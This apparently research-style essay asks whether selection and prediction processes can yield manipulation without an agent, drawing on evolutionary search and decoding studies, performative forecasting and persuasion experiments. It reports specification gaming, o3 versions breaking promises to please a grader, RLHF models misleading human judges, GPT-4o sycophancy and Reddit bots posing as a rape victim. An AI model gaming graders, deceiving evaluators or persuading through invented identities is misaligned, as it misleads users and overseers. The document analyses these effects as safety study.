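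Yudkowsky has since stressed that the essay is about how complicated human values are, and that its example is not literally about AI. A commenter objected that only wishes for very unlikely outcomes are unsafe. If the pump resets 99% of the futures in which the mother stays inside, it makes any other future at most 100 times as likely. A one-in-a-million explosion would then have at most a one-in-10,000 chance, and a rescue by the fire brigade would be far more likely. The danger comes from wishing for the mother to be farther away than an ordinary rescue would take her.

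In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky described the dangerous kind of problem as a search for inputs whose results score highly. Best-of-n sampling with a reward model only partly fits this description, because it scores the text without working out the text's results. A search scored by measured donations fits better, because the donations are a result of the text. Yudkowsky was also less worried about a system that only produced machine-checkable proofs than about one whose work people had to judge. Ngo thought that systems trained mainly to make predictions could become much more intelligent than people while remaining less agentic.

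The essay *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* reports a conversation in which one participant says the problem with AI lies in the difficulty of searching for powerful plans that don't kill everyone, though people tend to locate it in an AI that decides and acts. The same problem would therefore arise with an oracle, a system that only outputs plans for people to carry out. Chess shows that not every search for powerful plans is dangerous. Strong moves are hard for people to find, but a search for them is easy to specify and the moves harm no one. A search is risky when its possible outputs include harmful ones and the score fails to mark them down.

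The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed oracles in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several of his concerns, including that an oracle's answers might manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions. Whether this needs an agent depends on what the score covers. The charity's reward model scores each draft separately, so making the next request easier doesn't raise a draft's score. But suppose developers keep whichever version of a chatbot answers the largest share of its users' questions correctly over a month. Selection will then favour versions that happen to steer people towards easy questions, without anyone planning it.

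A contributor to the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* objects that a tool usually optimises its answer separately from how it presents it, so the presentation is not chosen to make the answer come true. The contributor thinks manipulative presentation would have to be specifically programmed. This is reasonable for a route planner, which computes the route before drawing it. The objection fails for the charity's software, which gives each text a single score covering its facts, their order and its tone, so a difference in any of these can determine which text is selected.

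### Blind search against evaluators

Digital evolution, in which programs or simulated organisms evolve inside a computer, provides the clearest evidence that exploitation needs no agent. The mutations are often random and made without information about the evaluator. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts from researchers whose searches had returned something other than what they wanted.

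In one case, a system called GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and tests checked whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. Another search scored programs by how closely their output matched target files. One program deleted the target files when it ran, and because of how the test was written, it and other programs then got perfect scores.

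The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. After a while, replication rates began to rise anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

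In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by starting with a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. No part of the player represented its opponents' memory. Selection favored moves that crashed opponents because they led to more wins.

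These accounts show that selection can find weaknesses in a system without having a model of it. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. The systems it exploited were also programs that reacted the same way every time and could be tested with very little computation. People vary, get suspicious and take time to respond, so a blind search would find their weaknesses much more slowly.

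Recent searches that use a language model instead of random mutation show the same pattern. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the model revised programs meant to shrink the working memory of another language model. The evaluator tested performance but did not check that the memory had become smaller. In two runs, the best program scored 95.6 because it was missing a piece of code and compressed nothing. After the researchers closed the loophole, the best scores in those runs were 68.2 and 27.0.

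*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version of the problem in which the scorer is a judge model. Some variants produce sequences of tokens that earn high marks without solving the task, and their descendants inherit this behavior. Such a sequence might mean nothing to a person, so this too is evidence only about scorers.

### Generators that pursue the score

The modern cases are less clear than the old ones because the generator may have learned what a score is. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system, in which a language model writes the new programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports users' accounts of its loopholes. One user said that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it. Loopholes remained common even though another AI system checked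 each experiment for known ones before it began. A missing piece of code could easily be an accident, but redefining length is harder to explain that way, and the model may have done it to raise the score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that has only learned habits that score well does not count. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, so the researchers changed what the models believed.

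Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If each copy wrote in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents had to set the two preferences against each other because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too. As a check, the researchers applied the method to models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in most tests.

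They then tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more. Choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete by breaking the promise. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that the leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%.

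Training that rewards cheating also strengthened the tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, reversing that preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

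The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also change more than a model's beliefs. None of the tests measured influence on people. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a language model inside a search produces candidates without regard to their score, as a mutation rule does. If the model believes that a human rater or a reward model will score its draft, it may write to get a high score from that scorer. The ranking step would then select from drafts already written to score well.

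Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, without any plan to produce a model that thinks about its grader. Yet later versions of o3 acted increasingly as if they were thinking about their grader. A scoring process that begins without an agent may therefore produce something more like one, which complicates the claim that manipulation needs no agent.

Comparing the winner with an unselected draft still isolates the effect of the ranking, because the same generator wrote both. A more direct test of whether selection alone can produce manipulation would use a generator with no reinforcement training, or one that makes only random changes.

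## Choosing the most probable text

A language model trained only to predict text has not been trained to pursue a reward, and argmax decoding scores its texts only by their probability. Even so, the most probable text is often one that hardly anyone would write, and under some conditions the search for it favours answers because of what happens after people read them.

### Why the most probable text is unusual

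If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 100 times, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, so people usually see close to 60 heads. A run of 100 heads comes up about once in 10²² attempts.

Decoding methods that favor the most probable text can get stuck repeating a phrase. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues used several decoding methods to produce 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With greedy decoding, 74% of the passages got stuck this way. With beam search, which here kept 16 partial texts at each step, 29% did. The rate was 0.3% for human writing and 0.2% for ordinary sampling.

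GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, so repetition reinforces itself. Human writing keeps returning to less predictable words, which Holtzman and colleagues attribute to people's habit of not stating the obvious. Ordinary sampling instead produced incoherent text, because it sometimes drew from the tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens. To prevent this, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 95%.

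Greedy decoding and beam search are approximations, so the repetition might have come from failing to find the true argmax. Exact search is sometimes feasible because adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so a program can drop any partial text that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ran such a search on a model that translated English into German. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty text. Beam search produced usable translations because it usually missed the true argmax, even when it kept 100 partial texts.

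In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) found the same problem in LLaMA-7B, a larger general-purpose model. Its most probable response was empty for 71% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 16% and 8% for two versions trained to follow instructions. They also showed that even a perfect model can have this problem. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, but one training example in a trillion is replaced by one of ten bad texts. Each bad text is then far more probable than any single good abstract, so choosing the most probable text returns a bad one, while sampling does so on average once in a trillion draws.

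Choosing the most probable text works better than sampling when the errors vary more than the rest of the text. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Sampled stories average ten errors, but the most probable story has none.

Looping has returned in reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave several of these models competition mathematics problems. With greedy decoding, a small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model used as its teacher looped in 4%. One cause is that a model may fail to learn which step makes progress. Suppose the right step has a probability of 70% in the training data, and restating an earlier fact has 30%. If the model cannot tell the right step from four others,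 it splits the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most probable step, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. More random sampling reduced looping, but the small model's responses remained longer than its teacher's.

Empty or endlessly repeated texts are unlikely to persuade anyone, but their selection shows that argmax favours options whose probability is concentrated in a few texts over options whose probability is spread across many. This can affect which answer is selected when the text includes both an answer and whatever comes after it.

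### Answers with predictable continuations

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4. Answer A has a hundred equally likely continuations and answer B only two.

| Answer | Probability of the answer | Continuations | Probability of each whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 100 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |

Sampling gives A 60% of the time. Greedy decoding also gives A if each answer is a single token. Choosing the most probable whole text gives B, because each text that begins with B is about 33 times as probable as any text that begins with A. Beam search with two partial texts keeps both answers at first, then also selects B.

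The score that argmax effectively gives an answer is

P(answer) × P(most probable continuation, given the answer)

The second factor is higher for answers that make the rest of the text easy to predict. Adding up the probabilities of all the continuations removes this factor, because they sum to 1, so A again scores highest.

The continuation may describe how people react. Suppose the charity's model writes an appeal and a supporter's reply as one text. Appeal A sets out the repair costs and could draw 100 different replies. Appeal B hints at blame and draws either an apology with a donation or a curt refusal. Argmax picks B because its probability is split among fewer replies. If the charity's software then cuts off the imagined reply and sends the appeal, real supporters receive a text that was chosen because of its predicted effect on them. The search favours predictable reactions, which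 need not be donations, so an appeal that everyone was predicted to delete unread would also score well.

### Byrnes's argument about interactive predictors

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a system built only to predict could start choosing its answers for their later effects. The danger arises in what he calls an interactive environment, where the system's outputs help determine what it reads next.

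In his main example, engineers ask a system to name a promising but little-explored material for solar cells. They then train it on journal articles about whatever material it names. Suppose articles about pyrite tend to be strange and implausible, while articles about hematite are clear. A system that judges each answer by how coherent it is together with the articles that would follow may name hematite even if pyrite is the better answer. In the table above, pyrite would be A and hematite would be B.

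In his second example, the interaction is accidental. A system has to complete a sentence about a new EU law, and its model of the world implies that someone is watching its outputs. One candidate completion is a plea for help, written as if from a mind trapped in a GPU (the type of chip that runs AI models) that will be tortured unless it is fed zeros. The plea is a very poor guess about EU law, but if the watcher obeys, the text that follows will be all zeros and therefore easy to predict.

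An example with invented numbers shows how the plea could be part of the most probable text. Suppose an ordinary continuation is 1,000 tokens long, and each token has a probability of about one in four. Any particular continuation then has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰. Suppose also that the plea has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and works once in 100 times, and that when it works, a run of zeros is almost certain to follow. The plea and the zeros together have a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁷, far higher than that of any ordinary continuation. Argmax over the whole text would therefore return the plea, though sampling would practically never produce it.

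A commenter replied that the solution is to sample, one of several milder ways to select an output. The system would then name pyrite with the same probability it assigned to pyrite being the right answer, however odd the articles were. The commenter also said the example was inconsistent. If the system predicts with certainty that naming pyrite will lead to confusing articles about pyrite, then their strangeness is already expected and should not lower the probability of pyrite.

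Byrnes accepted that this reasoning would be illogical, but thought a practical system might still make the mistake. When a system learns that a likely event causes an unlikely one, it has to raise the probability of the unlikely event or lower that of the likely one. People often get this wrong, and a system that compares a few possible stories by rough plausibility could too.

The same commenter's other reply was about gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a model slightly after each prediction to make the observed text more probable. If the model predicts a law about potatoes and the text mentions corn, training makes "corn" more probable. The plea is a bad prediction when the model makes it, so training makes it less probable, even though the zeros that follow are easy to predict. Training may still lead the model to predictions that are consistent with their own effects,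 but it stops at the first such set it reaches and doesn't search for the easiest one.

Byrnes agreed that training does not reward a search for predictable data, but argued that the behaviour could arise as a side effect. Someone watching television predicts the next image better if they recognise that a commercial break has begun, which also helps them predict the next few minutes. A capable predictor would learn to use these longer contexts. It might also learn how its outputs affect later inputs, because it looks for patterns everywhere. Another participant replied that a system that only predicts the next token gains nothing by looking ahead. The participant thought systems that fill in blanks or search for explanations might gain something, but was not convinced that training would encourage strategic behaviour.

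The replies are convincing for models that learn from stored text and then sample one token at a time. The commenter said that manipulation of this kind did not seem to occur in the systems of the time, and Byrnes left open whether it could occur in models like GPT-2. But choosing the most probable combination of an answer and the text that follows it produces the effect even when all the probabilities are consistent, so the effect does not depend on the faulty reasoning that Byrnes had to assume.

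### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can also affect events outside the text. Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" explores this through a general prediction machine whose forecasts might bring about what they describe. John_Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), argues that such a machine need not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because its model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic without identifying it as itself. This helps with the worry that the machine will plan its influence, but a search that keeps the forecasts that came true can favour self-fulfilling ones without any self-knowledge.

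Researchers use the term performative prediction for cases in which a prediction changes the outcome it concerns. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers act on the forecast. If the AI publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a bank run becomes

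f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% is accurate once published. These are the fixed points, where f(p) = p.

A proper scoring rule, often used to score forecasters, gives the highest expected score for reporting one's true belief, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of p for a bank run scores 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if the run happens, and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it doesn't. In the newspaper example, the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82. But announcing that a run is certain makes its probability 94.6% and raises the expected score to 0.89. The best reassuring forecast, about 3%, has an expected score of only 0.84. An AI that maximised expected score would therefore announce that a run is certain, overstating its probability, even though a run would probably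 not happen after a reassuring forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as desired. These rules are impractical, however, because the penalty for the same error varies enormously across the probability scale. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrary accuracy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a two-outcome model where the forecaster is audited.

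Even a scoring rule that guarantees accuracy can favor some fixed points (forecasts that remain accurate after people react to them) over others. If an accurate forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run scores higher than an accurate forecast of a 10% chance, the forecaster still gains by causing a run.

### What must be scored for influence to pay

Whether influence pays depends on what the search holds fixed. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of forecast p when the true probability is q. Influence can pay if the search chooses p to maximise

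S(p, f(p))

because changing the forecast also changes the outcome used to score it. Influence cannot pay if the search chooses p to maximise

S(p, q), with q fixed

because every forecast is then compared with the same outcome. After publication, the forecaster can measure the new probability and repeat the process. From 50%, the newspaper's forecast would drift down to 10%, and from 70% it would drift up to 90%. The result depends on the starting point, and no step favours an outcome for being easy to predict.

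Selection favors influence only if the score includes something that comes after the answer and depends on it, and the search evaluates each answer by that answer's own consequences. Ordinary training on stored text does not meet this condition, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. The condition is met when a search picks the most probable combination of an answer and its continuation. It is also met when a newspaper trains ten forecasting models on fixed data, publishes forecasts from each, and keeps the model with the best record, because this selects for forecasts that made themselves true.

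A forecast can still influence events after the incentive to influence them is removed. For example, a forecast of a bank run that drifts from 70% to 90% still contributes to the run. Removing the incentive can also reduce accuracy, because a stable model is not always an optimal one. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if it fits the data that its own use produces, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest error after its own effects are included. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model end up at the one with the highest error.

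Checking a forecaster's record will not always reveal influence either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Someone looking for influence would have to compare what happens with and without the forecast.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the best-known attempt to build a capable predictor without such incentives. His proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. LawZero, the organisation developing it, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training assistants to please people makes them sensitive to the consequences of their outputs, which leads to sycophancy and unintended goals.

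The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggested asking the AI about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no effect. The newspaper would ask how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw a forecast. This removes any reward for causing the run, but the answer may be wrong once the newspaper prints it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from a fixed set of records and may predict the effects of its own answers. Training may not reward the system for what happens after someone uses those answers, and developers may not use such results to choose between saved versions of the model. If developers later record what happened, they may use those records only as data for a new training run.

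The newspaper could then ask, "If we publish 90%, how likely is a run?" A separate program, the scaffold, would look for forecasts that stay accurate after publication. If it found several, it would choose among them by explicit rules. Under a rule that put safety first, it would choose 10% in this example. The choice would still influence the bank's customers, but anyone could inspect the reason for it.

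The design is also meant to keep the predictor from copying human goals. It stores most text as a record that someone made a claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. A plea for help in the training data would therefore be evidence about its author rather than an example of what to write.

Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that few possible predictors make them. They prove that

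P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and C measures how much training can increase that share. Like the n-fold bound on best-of-n sampling, the guarantee limits how much a process can multiply something rare. It is useful only if C and R are both small, and the paper argues that they are but does not measure them. The guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built around the predictor. The paper also gives requirements for labelling the data but no complete method for doing it.

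Critics question whether predicting can be kept separate from acting. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter noted that a program that classifies chess moves by quality is playing chess once someone makes the moves it rates highest. The commenter also argued that several models of the world might fit the same data, so a very capable system could choose between them in ways nobody could detect.

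A defender replied that an agent's outputs are dangerous because they are selected to cause an outcome, and would change if people planned to respond differently, whereas a predictor's outputs depend only on what is true. This is a good reply for most questions, but the defender explicitly excluded self-fulfilling prophecies, where the truth depends on how people respond. The 2026 design addresses that case by moving the choice into the scaffold.

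Other objections concern usefulness. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a system may be unable to learn what causes what without acting, and that developers who let their systems explore will stay ahead. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports doubts that it will arrive in time. If an agent chose its actions by their predicted results, the score would again depend on consequences. The agent's safety would then depend on the scaffold's rules and on outside checks, which *AI Safety* (2026) considers necessary even if the predictor has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

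## Experiments in which people's reactions supply the score

A search can score a text by counting people's reactions to it, such as clicks or approving votes. It can also score a text before anyone reads it, by using a model to predict those reactions.

The largest experiment used predictions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three studies with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The studies covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

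### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The researchers used 56,283 conversations from the first study, in which GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, had tried to persuade someone. They trained another copy of GPT-4o as a reward model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in the second study and 20 in the third. The reward model scored them, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

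This is best-of-n sampling repeated at every turn. The KL divergence of a conversation is the sum of the divergences of its turns, so seven selections, each from 12 candidates, can reach about 11 nats. A single selection would have to be made from about 160,000 complete conversations to move as far from the model's ordinary output.

The comparison group talked to the same models, given the same kinds of instructions, but received unselected replies, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of selection. Selection added 2.32 percentage points of opinion change for two open models, the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way,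 a tenfold increase in computing was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion. On that trend, choosing among 12 replies added about as much persuasion as an 18-fold increase in computing.

Selection achieved much less with models that companies had already trained heavily for conversation. In the second study, which used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, it changed the effect by −0.08 points, indistinguishable from zero. In the third, which used 20 candidates and models including xAI's Grok 3, it added 0.80 points. The precision-weighted average of the two results is 0.63 points. The increase from 12 candidates to 20 is too small to explain the difference between the studies, but sampling error could explain it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the company-trained models wrote more consistent replies, which left less variation to select from.

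Selection could probably achieve more than this, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instruction. The researchers had randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or supply facts and evidence. Telling the model to supply facts added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. This change of prompt had about as large an effect as selection did for the open models.

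After the researchers fine-tuned the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, opinion change was 0.26 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

The later studies used new listeners, so the reward model's preferences transferred to people whose reactions it had not learned from. But these listeners came from the same recruitment website and did the same task as the people who supplied the training data. The scorer also predicted influence, and every persuading model was instructed to persuade. The study therefore measures how much selection can increase influence when someone asks for it, and cannot show influence arising without such a request. The search was also not strictly non-agentic, because each score predicted a reply's effect on the listener, although the selection rule did not plan the rest of the conversation.

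Information about the individual participant made the messages only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave the persuading model or the reward model a participant's initial opinion, and in some tests also age, education, party and other details. This raised persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1.

### Less accurate replies

In the open models, selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, an effect nobody had requested. To measure accuracy, a language model with web access checked 466,769 factual claims from the three studies.

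False claims might persuade people better than true ones, in which case the reward model selected for them. Or the winning replies might share some other persuasive feature that tends to come with errors. In Sober's terms, the second case would be selection *of* inaccurate claims without selection *for* inaccuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that inaccuracy was a by-product and did not itself increase persuasion. Telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which could be due to chance, and the margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.3 points. This was a mild test, because the model made only slightly more false claims when told to invent facts. However, across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion after controlling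 for the total number of claims.

The researchers think the number of factual claims is what makes the conversations persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change, and the models and prompts that produced the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. Selection increased the number of claims in the open models' conversations by 1.15, which at 0.30 points each would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Unless the added claims were unusually effective, the reward model must also have favored something besides the number of claims, such as arguments that suit that point in the conversation.

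Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Selecting outputs by people's reactions is therefore unlikely to remove inaccurate claims, because people can't penalise errors they don't notice.

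Inaccuracy seems to matter more when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Telling a model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories. Both sides of a policy dispute can usually find true facts to cite, but a search for the most persuasive case for a conspiracy theory would probably have to favour false claims.

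### Headlines chosen by clicks

News sites were selecting text by people's reactions long before language models could write it. Upworthy, an American site known for uplifting stories, tested several headlines for a story by showing them to visitors at random and counting clicks. Choosing the headline with the most clicks is a way of selecting outputs by score, in which editors write the candidates and test visitors help score them. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of 32,487 such tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*.

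In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 versions of Upworthy's stories from tests that rewarded clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. The tests therefore favoured gloomier headlines, although nobody had asked for them.

That tilt is almost impossible to detect in a single test. The versions drew more than 370 million views and about 5.7 million clicks, an average of roughly 3,500 views and 54 clicks each. One more negative word would bring in about one extra click, while chance alone typically changes the difference between two headlines by about ten clicks. The more negative headline would therefore win about 55% of the time. Over 10,000 such pairs, it would win about 900 more tests than it lost, so a site that always kept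 the winner would gradually publish more negative headlines.

The click data do not measure how the headlines affected anyone's mood or beliefs. Editors also wrote the versions freely, so readers may have clicked because of something that came with the negative words, such as a clearer conflict or a more specific promise.

### Training on approval

Researchers can also use human approval to train the generator rather than to choose among its outputs. In an early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. People then had only a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

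Training made the answers more convincing to these people but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models produced selective or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tried. Nobody had told the models to mislead, but their reward did not distinguish correct answers from those that only looked correct.

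In a larger case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

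The update was mainly a case of training, but OpenAI also selected between whole models. Before the release, it let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test that specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the version that users preferred.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, especially since users in *Who's in Charge?* also gave more thumbs-up to replies that could weaken their own judgement. But the company is explaining its own mistake, and the update combined several changes. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused.

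### The Reddit experiment

One field experiment chose among candidate replies and tested the chosen ones on unsuspecting people. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users who find a reply convincing award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted replies there that were written by language models.

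According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a short delay. The score therefore came from a model's judgement, and the researchers used deltas only to measure the result.

Selecting by knockout tournament is noisier than ranking by score. The best of 16 replies has to win four comparisons in a row, so if the judge recognises the better reply 80% of the time, the best one wins the tournament only about 41% of the time.

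In one group of posts, the models received only the post, and 16.8% of their replies earned a delta. In another, they also received guesses about the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, and the rate was 18.0%. Ordinary human replies earned a delta 2.7% of the time. In a third group, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on past replies that won deltas, and the rate was 9.0%. Training on successful examples was disappointing here, as it was in the UK studies. However, the other two groups used several models, not just GPT-4o, so the difference may not be due to the training alone.

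The results cannot show how much the tournament contributed, because no group received a randomly chosen candidate and the human replies differed from the winning ones in many ways besides selection. The summary's rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers left out posts that were later deleted. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 comments over the whole experiment, or about 8%.

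The replies also contained serious deception. Linch notes that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A researcher had reviewed every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content, but these were still posted. The tournament may have favoured invented experiences because they made replies more convincing, or such experiences may have been just as common in the losing candidates. Counting them in the winning and losing replies would show whether the tournament favoured them, without posting anything new.

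### Outside the laboratory

The Reddit users had asked others to try to change their views, and researchers pay participants in survey experiments to read and respond. Under such conditions, AI can be very persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters prepared their issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than canvassers did.

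Much of this advantage came from the amount of text. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In the 2025 studies, conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message by the same model, so selecting one email may have less effect than selecting replies in a dialogue.

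The effects also fade. In the 2025 research, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after conversations without selected replies. In the 2026 research, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. If the 2.32 points from selection faded at similar rates, about 0.9 would remain after a month and 0.3 after five to ten months, but no study has measured this.

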